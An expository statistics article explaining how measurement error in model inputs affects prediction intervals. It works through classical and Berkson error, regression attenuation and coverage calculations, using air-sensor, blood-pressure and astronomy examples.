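# Prediction intervals when model inputs are measured with error

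## True inputs, recorded inputs and calibrated prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one new outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's next test result, with a stated probability, often 95%. Models compute these intervals from inputs, and many inputs are measurements of an underlying quantity, such as a sensor reading of a concentration, a survey estimate of a population average, or a test score meant to reflect an ability. Measurement error is the difference between the measurement and that quantity. It affects where an interval should lie and how wide it should be. Most research on measurement error concerns estimating relationships between variables. Much less concerns prediction, which *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) calls "notoriously difficult" in this setting.

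*Evaluation methods for low-cost particulate matter sensors* (Bean, 2021) compared air sensors costing under $300 each with reference instruments less than four metres away in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, for ten months in 2018 and 2019. Both measured PM₂.₅, the mass of fine particles in the air. Bean fitted a line relating the reference values to the sensor values, after raising both to the power 0.4 so that the errors had a similar spread at low and high concentrations. With five-minute data, a new sensor reading of 200 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) gave a best estimate of 138 and a 95% prediction interval from 90 to 199. The reading falls just outside that interval because the sensor reads high at such concentrations. A second sensor of the same model gave a best estimate of 148 and an interval from 97 to 213.

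The true input, X, is the quantity the outcome depends on, and usually nobody observes it exactly. In Bartlesville it is the concentration in the air around the two devices. The recorded input, W, is the noisy measurement the model receives, here the cheap sensor's reading of 200. The outcome, Y, is the quantity to predict, here the reference instrument's reading. The scatter is the random variation in the outcome for a given true input. Even if the concentration were known exactly, the reference instrument's reading would vary a little from one occasion to the next.

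### Classical, Berkson and nondifferential error

In classical error, the recorded input W is the true input X plus an error U that is independent of X, so W = X + U. A device whose readings fall randomly around the true value has this kind of error. Carroll and Ruppert's (2002) short course on measurement error gives an example from the Framingham Heart Study, where the true input was a person's long-term average blood pressure and the recorded input was an average over two examinations.

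Berkson error U is instead independent of the recorded input W, and the true input is X = W + U. It arises, for example, when a technician sets a dose and the dose received varies around the setting, or when researchers assign everyone in a group the group's value. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes this error among workers who are all assigned the same estimated exposure but whose true exposures deviate from it.

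Classical error makes the recorded inputs more variable than the true ones, since Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U), whereas Berkson error makes the true inputs more variable, since Var(X) = Var(W) + Var(U). To tell the two apart, Carroll and Ruppert ask whether anyone could repeat the individual measurement. A nurse can take a second blood pressure reading, but looking up a nominal dose again returns the same number. They also warn that the distinction can be hard to draw in practice, and that one input may have both kinds of error. Heffernan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic spatial filtering approach to mitigate underestimation bias*, argue for the classical model when a cheap sensor sits next to a reference instrument, because the sensor gives a noisy version of the concentration at that spot. They consider the Berkson model suitable for values averaged over an area. A sensor used to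 represent the exposure of a whole neighbourhood would plausibly have both kinds of error.

A separate assumption is that the error is nondifferential, meaning that the recorded input W carries no further information about the outcome Y once the true input X is known. The distribution of Y given both X and W is then the same as the distribution of Y given X alone. Carroll and Ruppert find this reasonable for blood pressure, because it is hard to believe that a two-day average reveals anything about a person's risk of heart disease that the true long-term average does not. They leave the question open for a diet study in which the outcome comes from a food questionnaire and the recorded input comes from telephone interviews about what the same women ate. A woman who understates her fat intake in one may well understate it in the other. Researchers can test the assumption only if they observe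 the true input in some cases.

There is a similar doubt about the air sensors. Bean's cheap sensors, which work by light scattering, agreed better with an optical reference instrument than with one that measures how particles on a filter weaken beta rays. If unusual particle sizes bias both optical devices in the same direction, the sensor reading helps to predict the optical instrument's reading even when the true concentration is known, and the error is differential. Bean's comparison does not show whether this happened. Such error would not by itself invalidate an interval fitted directly to pairs of sensor and reference values, but it would undermine any calculation that uses the true concentration as an intermediate step.

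Input error has three common sources. The measuring process adds noise, as when two nurses read the same gauge differently. Finite sampling adds error when the true input is an average but the record covers only some of the values, as when an average over many years is estimated from two examinations. Instrument calibration error is an offset or scale error shared by all readings from one instrument or batch. Heffernan and colleagues cite evidence that a widely used brand of PM₂.₅ sensor reads about twice the reference value.

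### Coverage overall and in particular cases

A confidence interval for an average is much narrower than a prediction interval for one outcome. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to n pairs of readings and outcomes, and the outcomes vary around the line with standard deviation s. At the average reading, the two 95% intervals extend to either side by about

- 1.96 × s × √(1/n) for the average outcome (a confidence interval), and
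- 1.96 × s × √(1 + 1/n) for one new outcome (a prediction interval).

With 400 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 0.1s to each side and the prediction interval about 1.96s. More data shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but hardly change the prediction interval, because a new outcome varies around its average however well the analyst knows that average.

Coverage is how often intervals contain the outcome. Intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated probability, and coverage below that probability is called undercoverage. Jiang and Ma write the usual requirement as Pr{Y ∈ C(W)} ≥ 1 − α, where C(W) is the interval computed from the reading W and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. This requirement concerns marginal coverage, which averages over all cases. Conditional coverage is the coverage among cases with a given input value or noise level, for example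 Pr{Y ∈ C(W) | W = w} at reading w. Marginal coverage can meet the requirement even when conditional coverage is far too low for some readings. For example, if nine readings in ten are low and their intervals cover 99% of outcomes, coverage of only 59% at the remaining high readings still gives 95% overall.

Coverage can vary widely with conditions. *Spatial-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Low-Cost PM₂.₅ Sensors* (2026) compares two ways of building intervals for low-cost sensors in California and the Northeast United States. GeoConformal prediction sizes each interval from past errors, giving more weight to nearby sites. Monte Carlo dropout runs a neural network many times with random parts switched off and sets the interval's width from the variation in its output. During wildfires, when the sensor and monitor were close together, the intervals contained 61% of elevated observations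 under GeoConformal prediction and 71% under Monte Carlo dropout. At larger separations, the figures were 83% and 44%.

Selecting difficult cases by their high outcomes is a harsher test than selecting them by their readings, because an outcome that overshoots its interval is likely to be a high one. Heffernan and colleagues show a related asymmetry with sensors in Baltimore. A regression of reference values on sensor readings predicted about 20 µg/m³ for one day in December 2019, when the reference instrument showed about 35. Over six months, the regression classified 23% of the moderate or unhealthy hours as "good" but misclassified only 4% of the good hours. They prove that such a regression tends to predict too low when the true concentration is high, even when the underlying linear model is correct. Predictions can therefore be right on average at every reading but wrong on average at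 high true inputs. The same is true of coverage, so a claim of conditional coverage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it conditions on recorded or true values.

### Three targets

People use the phrase "prediction interval" for at least three different targets:

- the outcome given the recorded input, which is the next Y for a case with reading w;
- the average outcome at the true input, which is the mean of Y at whatever value of X lies behind the reading;
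- the outcome given an exact input, which is the next Y when somebody supplies the value of X itself.

Bean's article shows how easily a reference instrument's reading can be confused with the true concentration. The fitted line predicts the reference reading from a sensor reading, but Bean presents the range from 90 to 199 as 95% certain to contain the true concentration. Both interpretations hold if the reference instrument has negligible error, as Heffernan and colleagues explicitly assume for theirs. Otherwise the interval also includes the reference instrument's scatter. If that instrument is right on average and the sensor's error is nondifferential, the interval will usually be wider than it needs to be to cover the true concentration 95% of the time.

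Jiang and Ma object to a different substitution. Some earlier work fits a model to noisy inputs and then "predicts" outcomes for cases whose inputs are free of error. This is a sensible aim if a better instrument will be available when the predictions are made, but it is little help to someone who will only ever have the cheap sensor. That person needs the outcome given the recorded input, and Jiang and Ma explain why it is hard to obtain from a model of how Y depends on X. When the error is nondifferential, the density of the outcome at a given reading is

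f(y | w) = ∫ f(y | x) f(x | w) dx.

The first factor describes how the outcome depends on the true input, and the second describes which true inputs could have produced the reading. Under classical error, the second factor depends on how common each true input is. A sensor reading of 200 might come from a concentration of 130 or 160, and which is likelier depends partly on how often each concentration occurs. Bean's claim that a sensor's uncertainty at 35 µg/m³ does not depend on the range of concentrations observed during its evaluation therefore seems too strong. It may be nearly true when the error is small compared with the spread of concentrations.

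### A constructed example

The following example, constructed for illustration, makes it possible to calculate these differences exactly. The true input X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The outcome is

Y = 2X + scatter,

where the scatter is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The recorded input is W = X + U, with classical error U that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true input, the error and the scatter are independent of one another, so the error is nondifferential. The readings have variance 5, of which the true input contributes 4. The reliability ratio λ, the variance of the true input divided by the variance of the recorded input, is therefore 0.8. Carroll and Ruppert use a noisier simulation in their course, with a reliability ratio of 0.5.

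The example simplifies the problem by taking all the variances as known. Jiang and Ma point out that in a normal linear model like this one, pairs of readings and outcomes cannot determine the slope if both the error variance and the scatter variance are unknown. An analyst then needs more data, such as repeated readings of the same cases.

Suppose the true input is 2 and the average outcome at that input is 4. Someone who knows the input exactly can give the interval 4 ± 1.96, or 2.04 to 5.96, which will contain the outcome 95% of the time. Now suppose the sensor reads 3, an error of one standard deviation, which is not unusual. An analyst who treats this reading as exact calculates the interval in the same way and gets 6 ± 1.96, or 4.04 to 7.96. This interval just misses the average outcome of 4 and has only about a 48% chance of containing the actual outcome.

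A mismatch can also leave an interval too wide. If an interval is centred on the average outcome at a given reading and contains 95% of the outcomes there, it will contain 2X more than 95% of the time, because 2X excludes the outcome's random scatter. The 48% figure applies to one combination of true input and reading. Coverage at a reading of 3 is an average over all the true inputs that could have produced it, and in this population most of those are below 3.

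## Why a model fitted to noisy inputs still predicts the average correctly

An analyst who knows that the outcome averages twice the true input will predict 6 from a reading of 3 if they treat the reading as exact. Someone who knows nothing about the sensor can do better with a direct fit, which regresses past outcomes on the recorded inputs without correcting for measurement error. In the constructed example, the fitted slope approaches 1.6 instead of 2 as pairs accumulate, so the direct fit predicts 4.8 at a reading of 3. The slope understates how much the outcome changes with the true input, but 4.8 is exactly the average outcome among cases with a reading of 3.

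### How input error flattens the line

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, minimises the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With many pairs, the slope approaches Cov(Y, W) / Var(W), where the covariance measures how far outcomes and readings vary together. Suppose that Y = β₀ + βX + scatter and W = X + U, with the error U independent of both the true input and the scatter. Then

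- Cov(Y, W) = β Var(X), because the error is unrelated to the outcome and contributes nothing;
- Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U), because the error does add to the spread of the readings.

The fitted slope therefore approaches β Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)), which is λβ. In the example this is 8/5, or 1.6. In Carroll and Ruppert's simulation, where λ is 0.5, a true slope of 1 falls to 0.5. Statisticians call this flattening "attenuation" or "regression dilution". The derivation uses only variances and covariances, so it holds whether or not the inputs are normally distributed.

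The intercept also changes, from β₀ to β₀ + (1 − λ)βμ, where μ is the mean of the true inputs. If the true inputs in the example had a mean of 10 instead of 0, the direct fit would approach 4 + 1.6W. That line and the true one, 2X, both give 20 at an input of 10, because input error changes the slope but not the prediction at the mean.

The amount of rotation depends on the population as well as the instrument. With the same sensor, the slope would fall to 1 if the population's true inputs had a variance of 1, but only to about 1.88 if their variance were 16. Collecting more pairs does not correct the slope. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), a study of machine learning in astronomy, found that the size of the bias depends mainly on the precision of the inputs, and much less on the precision of the outcomes or the number of training examples.

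Berkson error does not bias the estimated slope toward zero. Because the error is unrelated to the recorded input W, Cov(Y, W) equals β Var(W), and dividing by Var(W) gives the true slope β. For example, a regression on the doses a technician set recovers the true slope even when the delivered doses vary around those settings.

### Why the flatter line predicts better

In the example, a reading of 3 can come from a true input of 2 with an error of +1, or from a true input of 4 with an error of −1. The errors are equally likely, but true inputs near 2 are more common than true inputs near 4, so the first explanation is the better bet. When the true input and the error are both normal, the average true input behind a reading is

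E[X | W] = λW + (1 − λ)μ.

For a reading of 3, this gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Economists use the same formula in empirical Bayes shrinkage, where they estimate many effects at once and pull each noisy estimate towards the overall mean. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) derives the formula for the case where all the estimates have the same standard error.

Carroll and Ruppert show that when the error is nondifferential, the average outcome for a given reading W is E[Y | W] = β₀ + βE[X | W]. In the example, this is 2 × 2.4 = 4.8. Substituting the formula for E[X | W] gives a line with slope λβ and intercept β₀ + (1 − λ)βμ, which is the same line that the direct fit approaches.

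A comparison of prediction errors confirms this. If an analyst predicts bW for some slope b, the error is Y − bW = (2 − b)X + scatter − bU, and its variance is

4(2 − b)² + 1 + b².

With b = 2, the true slope, the first term is zero and the variance is 5. With b = 1.6, the variance is 0.64 + 1 + 2.56 = 4.2, the minimum over all slopes. The true slope does worse because it doubles the sensor's error in every prediction. Predictions from the true slope are right on average over the whole population, but they are 1.2 too high at a reading of 3 and 1.2 too low at a reading of −3.

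*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) nevertheless treats the flattening as a fault to remove, because models trained on noisy inputs predict high values too low and low values too high, even with perfectly balanced training data and perfect labels. Predictions do err this way when cases are grouped by their true input. Among cases with a true input of 4, the average outcome is 8, but the direct fit predicts 6.4 on average, while 2W averages 8. Among cases with a reading of 4, however, the average outcome is 6.4, so the direct fit is correct on average and 2W, which predicts 8, is too high.

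No function of the reading alone can be right on average in both groupings, since one requires 2W and the other 1.6W. An astronomer comparing extreme stars might reasonably accept a larger typical error to avoid understating them. The direct fit is the better choice for someone who has a reading and wants to predict the outcome. The 2025 paper also notes that when the errors are much larger than the range of true inputs, the model predicts the mean for every case. The mean is the best possible prediction when the reading carries no information about the true input.

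### Lindley's condition

In 1947 the statistician D. V. Lindley studied when a linear regression stays linear once its variables contain error, and expressed the new coefficients in terms of the old ones. Giertych, Williams and Ghosh (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error*, write that Lindley established that the interval from an ordinary linear regression is appropriate for the observed outcome, as long as the true inputs and the measurement errors have the same distributions when the analyst fits the model as when they use it.

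Under that condition, the model predicts the average correctly because the new reading and outcome come from the same population as the pairs used to fit it, and regression describes how two quantities vary together in a population, whatever produced them. Bartlett noted in 1949 that a regression equation can still be used for prediction when its input contains error, but that it may not describe the relation between the underlying quantities.

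Unchanged distributions do not guarantee that the average outcome follows a straight line, which was the other part of Lindley's question. It does if the true input is the sum of four independent quantities, each with mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution, and the error is a fifth quantity of the same kind. The reading is then the sum of all five, and by symmetry each accounts for a fifth of it on average, so E[X | W] = 0.8W, whatever distribution they share. The normal example is one such case, because a normal variable with variance 4 has the same distribution as the sum of four independent normal variables with variance 1. If the error is normal and the true input is not, the average true input is not a straight-line function of the reading.

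The general conditions took time to settle. In *A regression problem*, Lindley (1951) acknowledged a flaw in the earlier solution of one special case, credited Evelyn Fix with correcting it, and supplied a part that was still missing. None of this affects the argument that the regression remains suitable for prediction when conditions are unchanged.

### Several inputs and polynomial curves

Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove that the direct fit predicts correctly in a wider class of models. Their linear model has exact inputs Z as well as true inputs X that the analyst sees only as readings W = X + U. The outcome is a linear function of Z and X plus scatter, and the outcome may have its own measurement error. They assume that

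- the exact inputs, the true inputs, the scatter and the pair of measurement errors are independent of one another and have finite variances, though the error in the outcome may be correlated with the error in the readings;
- the exact inputs have a nonsingular covariance matrix, so that none is constant or an exact linear combination of the others, and so do the readings;
- the scatter and both measurement errors have mean zero;
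- the true inputs and both measurement errors are jointly normal.

The exact inputs and the scatter can have any distribution. Kukush and Senko remark that the result would be unsurprising if all the variables were normal, because normal variables always depend on one another linearly.

The proof uses normality at one step, to write each true input as a linear function of the readings plus a remainder that is independent of them. Substituting this into the model gives a linear relation between the outcome and the observed inputs. The coefficients on the exact inputs are unchanged, those on the readings are different, and the new error term is independent of all the observed inputs. Least squares estimates these new coefficients consistently, so the estimates approach the correct values as the sample grows. The direct fit's prediction therefore converges with probability one to E[Y | Z, W],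 which has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction from those inputs.

The theorem allows the two measurement errors to be correlated, so it covers some differential error. Suppose that in the running example the outcome's error and the sensor's error had a covariance of 0.5, which could happen if two optical devices respond similarly to unusual particles. The direct slope would approach (8 + 0.5)/5 = 1.7, which is correct for predicting the recorded outcome. To predict the average outcome at the true input instead, an analyst would have to know the covariance and subtract it from the numerator, which returns the slope to 1.6.

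The assumption that the exact inputs are independent of the true ones is more restrictive, since an exact input such as wind speed can affect pollution. Carroll and Ruppert give the coefficients for correlated inputs. Suppose that X = Z + V, where the exact input Z has variance 3, V is independent of it with variance 1, and all the variables are normal. The outcome still depends only on X, with slope 2. A direct fit on Z and the noisy reading W approaches Z + W, so it assigns a coefficient of 1 to Z although Z has no effect of its own. This coefficient would mislead a researcher looking for causes, but it is useful for prediction because Z helps to estimate X from W. Including Z cuts the prediction error variance from 4.2 to 3.

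Kukush and Senko also prove this result for polynomials of known degree in a single noisy input, under similar assumptions. Let the outcome be X² plus scatter, with the true inputs and errors of the running example. The true inputs behind a reading then have mean 0.8W and variance 0.8, so

E[X² | W] = 0.64W² + 0.8.

This is still a quadratic, and a direct quadratic fit converges to it. At a reading of 3, it gives 6.56. Squaring the reading gives 9, which is too high. Squaring the shrunken value of 2.4 gives 5.76, which is too low because it ignores the spread of the true inputs around 2.4. So when the relation is curved, putting the shrunken reading into the true formula does not give the correct average.

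The fitted polynomial must include all the lower powers. If the true inputs had a mean of 10, the average of X² at a given reading W would include a linear term, 3.2W, even though the true relation has none. An analyst who omitted the term for that reason would fit the wrong curve. Kukush and Senko warn of "huge prediction errors" from incomplete polynomials and from linear models without an intercept.

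They conclude that "consistent estimators of regression parameters are useless in the prediction problem" when the errors for the new case have the same size and covariance structure as those in the fitting data. An error-corrected fit, which estimates how the outcome depends on the true input, would recover the slope of 2 in the running example, and the analyst would then have to multiply it by λ to get back to 1.6. The condition on the new case covers only its errors, but λ also depends on the spread of the true inputs. The model keeps that spread fixed by treating the new case as another draw from the same population. Kukush and Senko advise against the direct fit when a model built from experimental data is used on new cases with different errors.

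### Relations that change form

When the inputs are normal, linear and polynomial relations keep their form, and Kukush and Senko show that exponential and trigonometric ones do too. They regard this as exceptional among curved relations and give a counterexample in which the outcome depends on the absolute value |X + a|. Averaging over the true inputs behind each reading rounds off the corner of its V-shaped graph. With a = 0 and the inputs of the running example, the average of |X| at a reading of 0 is about 0.71, whereas a V with its corner at zero predicts 0. More data would not close this gap, because no V can match the rounded curve.

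The logistic curve, a standard model for the probability of a disease, also changes form when its input is measured with error. If the risk of heart disease is a logistic function of true blood pressure, the risk at a given reading is an average over people with different true pressures, so it does not follow a logistic curve exactly. Carroll and Ruppert call the difference between the regression on the true input and the regression on the measured input "the key factoid of measurement error problems".

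Even when the outcome has a straight-line relationship with the true input, its average can follow a curve when plotted against the reading if the true inputs are not normal. Suppose the true input is either −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the rest of the running example is unchanged. The variances are the same as before, so the direct fit's slope still approaches 1.6. But a reading of 1 almost certainly comes from a true input of 2, and the average outcome at that reading is 3.86, while the line predicts 1.6. At a reading of 3, the average outcome is 4.0 and the line predicts 4.8. The curve of average outcomes is S-shaped, rising steeply near zero and levelling off at −4 and 4. The direct fit gives the best straight line for prediction, but at most readings that line is wrong on average.

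The remedy is a flexible regression on W that learns its shape from the data, such as a spline or a neural network. With enough pairs of W and Y, and if conditions don't change, it can approach E[Y | W] without knowledge of the measurement error. Jiang and Ma accept this approach as valid but object that it discards what the analyst knows about how Y depends on X. Using that knowledge improved prediction substantially in their simulations, which had curved relations, non-normal inputs and samples of 100 and 500. Calling error-corrected estimates "useless" is therefore too strong outside Kukush and Senko's models, at least in samples of that size.

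### Scatter and input error that the data cannot separate

Pairs of readings and outcomes cannot by themselves determine the slope of the normal linear model, because a joint normal distribution has no features beyond its means, variances and covariance. In the running example Var(W) is 5, Cov(Y, W) is 8 and Var(Y) is 17. These three numbers have to determine four unknowns: the slope, the variance of the true input, the error variance and the scatter variance. Many combinations fit equally well, including these:

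| True slope | Variance of true input | Error variance | Scatter variance | Average outcome at a reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 2.125 | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0 | 4.8 |

In the first row the sensor is perfect and the outcome is highly variable, while in the last row the sensor is noisy and the true input completely determines the outcome. Every slope between 1.6 and 2.125 is possible, and even an unlimited number of pairs would not narrow the range, so statisticians say that the slope is not identified.

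These explanations all imply the same joint distribution of readings and outcomes, and therefore the same average outcome at every reading and the same error variance of 4.2. An analyst does not need to choose between them to make predictions. Even an analyst who attributes all of that variance to the outcome, when most of it comes from the sensor, will predict correctly as long as conditions stay the same.

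This difficulty arises only with normal inputs. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) point out that the slope cannot be determined when the errors and the true input are both normal. Reiersøl (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, studied the general conditions for identifying it. Non-normal inputs can supply the missing information. In the two-valued example, the readings cluster around −2 and 2, so the error variance can be estimated from the spread within each cluster. The non-normality that makes the average outcome depart from a straight line therefore also makes the true slope recoverable. When the inputs are only slightly non-normal, though, estimating the slope from their shape is likely to require a great deal of data.

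Outside information is usually more practical. Carroll and Ruppert recommend observing the true input in a subsample where possible, and otherwise taking repeated readings or using an error variance from a similar study. If two readings of the same case have independent errors, the variance of their difference is twice the error variance, because the true input cancels out. Sometimes each input comes with its own standard error, as when the input is an estimate of a teacher's effect on pupils. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) describes a classical estimator that consistently estimates the true slope in that case. In the running example, an analyst who learns that the error variance is 1 can subtract it from the variance of the readings to get a slope of 8/(5 − 1) = 2, which is the slope to use when the exact input is known.

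## How prediction intervals become too narrow

In the running example, an analyst who knows the sensor's error variance can recover the true slope of 2 and the scatter variance of 1. These two numbers give a correct 95% interval when the input is exact, but one that is much too narrow when the input is a noisy reading. Cases with the same reading have different true inputs, and therefore different average outcomes, so the variance of outcomes at a given reading is 4.2 rather than 1.

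### Where the extra variance comes from

Let g(x) be the average outcome at true input x. When the error is nondifferential, the variance of the outcome among cases with reading w is

Var(Y | W = w) = E[Var(Y | X) | W = w] + Var(g(X) | W = w).

This is the law of total variance, applied to cases that share a reading. The first term is the scatter, averaged over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. The second is the variance in the average outcome from one of those inputs to another. It is zero only if the reading determines the true input exactly or g is constant over all the inputs compatible with the reading.

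For a straight line with slope β, the second term is β² Var(X | W = w). When the true input and the error are both normal, the best estimate of the true input is λW + (1 − λ)μ, and it misses by

(1 − λ)(X − μ) − λU.

The variance of this miss is (1 − λ)²σ_X² + λ²σ_U², where σ_X² is the variance of the true input and σ_U² is the error variance. Since λ = σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_U²), this simplifies to λσ_U². With scatter variance σ², the variance of the outcome at any reading is therefore

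σ² + β²λσ_U².

In the running example, the true inputs that produce a reading of 3 have mean 2.4 and variance 0.8. About 95% of them lie between 0.65 and 4.15, so their average outcomes range from 1.3 to 8.3 before scatter is added. The total variance of the outcome is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the uncertain input accounts for about three quarters of it.

Carroll and Ruppert write the same quantity as σ² + (1 − λ)β²σ_X². Input error can therefore add at most β²σ_X², which is 16 in the running example. With a useless sensor, the variance would be 17, the full variance of the outcome. In their simulation, the scatter variance is 1/9 and the variance at a given reading is 0.61, which is 5.5 times as large.

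If the relation is curved, the extra variance depends on the reading, because the same uncertainty about the input adds more variance where the curve is steep. Kukush and Senko derive the variance for a quadratic. When the outcome is X² plus scatter, with the inputs of the running example, their formula gives a variance of 2.28 + 2.05w² at a reading of w. The variance is about 2.3 at a reading of 0 and 20.7 at a reading of 3, although the scatter variance is 1 throughout.

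### Coverage when the width includes only the scatter

Suppose an interval has the right centre, E[Y | W], but extends only zσ to each side, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the linear normal case, the outcome's distance from the centre is normal with variance σ² + β²λσ_U². The interval contains the outcome when that distance is at most zσ, which happens with probability

2Φ(zσ / √(σ² + β²λσ_U²)) − 1,

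where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the running example this is 2Φ(1.96/2.05) − 1, or about 66%.

Coverage depends only on the ratio of the variance added by input error to the scatter variance. Coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls below 90% once input error adds more than about 42% to the scatter variance, and in the running example it adds 320%. With the same sensor and a scatter variance of 16 instead of 1, coverage would be 93%. Omitting the input error therefore reduces coverage most when the outcome follows the true input closely, which is also when a model looks most precise. In Carroll and Ruppert's simulation, coverage would be about 60%. In one of Jiang and Ma's simulations, the standard deviation is only 0.1 for the scatter and 0.3 for the input error, and the outcome rises by about 4 for each unit of the true input in the middle of its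 range. A scatter-only interval in that middle range would contain roughly 13% of outcomes, even with a perfect centre.

Collecting more pairs of readings and outcomes does not improve coverage. As the sample grows, the estimates of the slope, the reliability ratio and the scatter variance converge to their true values, and the interval converges to the one with 66% coverage. If anything, a small sample gives slightly better coverage, because the usual formula widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + 1/n) to allow for uncertainty about the fitted line, and this factor approaches 1 as n grows.

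Taking more readings of each case does improve coverage. Carroll and Ruppert note that averaging m readings with independent errors divides the error variance by m. If every case in the running example had four readings instead of one, the error variance would fall to 0.25 and the coverage of a scatter-only interval would rise to 84%. The table shows how coverage changes with the error variance, both for this interval and for one centred on 2W, the true slope times the raw reading.

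| Error variance | Reliability ratio | Variance of outcome at a given reading | Coverage of E[Y given W] ± 1.96 | Coverage of 2W ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 84% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 66% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 9 | 49% | 37% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 40% | 19% |

An interval with the right centre has coverage of at least about 37%, because the variance at a given reading cannot exceed 17. Coverage can fall toward zero when the interval is centred on 2W, because the prediction error then has variance 1 + 4σ_U², which grows without limit as the sensor gets worse.

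### Four intervals from one reading

Someone with a reading of 3 might construct any of the following intervals. The coverage figures are averages over all readings.

| Centre | Variance used for the width | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit, 4.8 | 4.2, from its own residuals | 0.78 to 8.82 | 95% |
| Direct fit, 4.8 | 1, the scatter alone | 2.84 to 6.76 | 66% |
| True slope times the reading, 6 | 1, the scatter alone | 4.04 to 7.96 | 62% |
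| True slope times the reading, 6 | 5, from its own residuals | 1.62 to 10.38 | 95% |

Most of the undercoverage comes from the width. Replacing the correct width with the scatter-only width lowers coverage from 95% to 66%, and then replacing the correct centre with 2W lowers it only to 62%. The flattened slope of the direct fit does not harm the interval, although it looks like the obvious defect when the input is noisy.

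The last row shows that an interval with a poor centre can still have 95% coverage overall if its width reflects the centre's actual errors. Jiang and Ma set the width this way. They first fix a centre, then look for a distance such that the outcome lies farther than that from the centre in no more than 5% of cases. A poor centre makes that distance longer, here 4.38 instead of 4.02, but the interval still has the stated marginal coverage.

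The variance of 5 in the last row is the sum of 4.2 and 0.8. The first part is the variance of the outcomes around their average at each reading, which is 1.6W. The second part arises because the centre, 2W, differs from that average by 0.4W, and the mean square of this difference is 0.16 × 5 = 0.8.

### Berkson error

Now suppose that W is a technician's setting and the input has Berkson error, still with variance 1. The slope and scatter are as before, so

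Y = 2W + 2U + scatter.

A regression on the settings recovers the slope of 2 without any correction, and 2W is the correct average outcome at every setting. The variance around that average is σ² + β²σ_U² = 5, so an interval of 2W ± 1.96 covers about 62% of outcomes. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent formula for a linear function of several inputs.

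The reliability ratio does not appear in this variance. Under classical error, knowing the distribution of true inputs reduces the variance of the true input at a given reading from 1 to 0.8. Under Berkson error, the setting is already the best estimate of the true input, and the full error variance remains. Scatter-only intervals with the right centre therefore cover 62% of outcomes under Berkson error and 66% under classical error of the same variance.

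Berkson error does not bias the slope of a straight line, but it adds variance that the prediction interval must include. An analyst who knows only that the slope is unbiased could easily overlook this. An ordinary regression of outcomes on settings includes the extra variance, since its residual variance approaches 5.

### How analysts end up with the wrong width

Prediction intervals can become too narrow when they use the scatter variance from an error-corrected fit. A common way to estimate this variance is to take the variance of the outcomes around the corrected line, evaluated at the raw readings, and subtract the part due to input error. In the running example, that gives 5 − 4 = 1. This is the right variance for outcomes at a known true input, but a prediction interval based on a noisy reading also needs to include the part that was subtracted.

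Astronomers often want to estimate the smaller figure itself. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (Andreon and Hurn, 2012) reviews methods for relating properties of objects such as galaxies. It separates measurement noise from "intrinsic scatter", the real variation among objects with the same true input. Among the red galaxies of a cluster, for example, the scatter in colour indicates how much their histories of star formation differ. Astronomers remove telescope noise because it is unrelated to those histories.

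The same review also describes using these relations to predict a quantity that is hard to measure from one that is easy to measure. Its example is predicting a galaxy cluster's mass from its richness, which is roughly the number of galaxies it contains. A graph of mass against richness shows the fitted line with a shaded band for uncertainty about the line, and dashed lines one intrinsic scatter above and below it. Andreon and Hurn explain that the points lie off the line because of measurement error as well as intrinsic scatter. A reader who took the dashed lines for a 68% prediction band would be overconfident. In the running example, a band of one scatter standard deviation on either side of 2W contains only about 35% of outcomes.

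Their algebra also shows that, for a line with slope a, the variance of the outcome around the line at the recorded input is the intrinsic scatter variance, plus any measurement variance in the outcome, plus a² times the variance of the input error. The total is 5 in the running example. Averaged over readings, this is the right variance for an interval centred on 2W, but it is more than is needed for an interval centred on 1.6W.

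The same mistake can occur without any correction for measurement error when the model is fitted to laboratory data. Suppose engineers set the true input precisely, record the outcomes, and fit a line with slope 2 and residual variance 1. Their interval contains 95% of new outcomes in the laboratory. In the field, the input comes from a sensor with error variance 1, and an interval computed with the same formula contains only 62% of outcomes. Further laboratory tests would not reveal the problem, because the interval is calibrated for exact inputs.

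Another mistake is to report an interval for an average as if it were an interval for one outcome. With 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average outcome at a reading of 0 extends about 0.2 to each side and would contain about 8% of individual outcomes. The error gets worse with more data, and with 1,600 pairs the interval would contain about 4%.

An interval may instead be meant to contain the average outcome at the true input, 2X. It must then allow for the uncertain input but not for the scatter, so at a reading of 3 it runs from 1.29 to 8.31. It contains the outcome itself about 91% of the time, a much smaller shortfall, because scatter is the smaller part of the variance here. Kukush and Senko call predicting the outcome itself "individual prediction" and predicting the average at the true input "mean prediction". They show that the best prediction is the same for both when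 the error is nondifferential. The centre of a published interval, 4.8 here, therefore doesn't show which of the two the interval was meant to contain.

### Ordinary residuals already contain the input error

In ordinary regression, standard software computes the width of a prediction interval from the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted line. The inputs used to fit that line were measured with error, so the residuals already include the effect of that error. Adding a further allowance for input error would count it twice.

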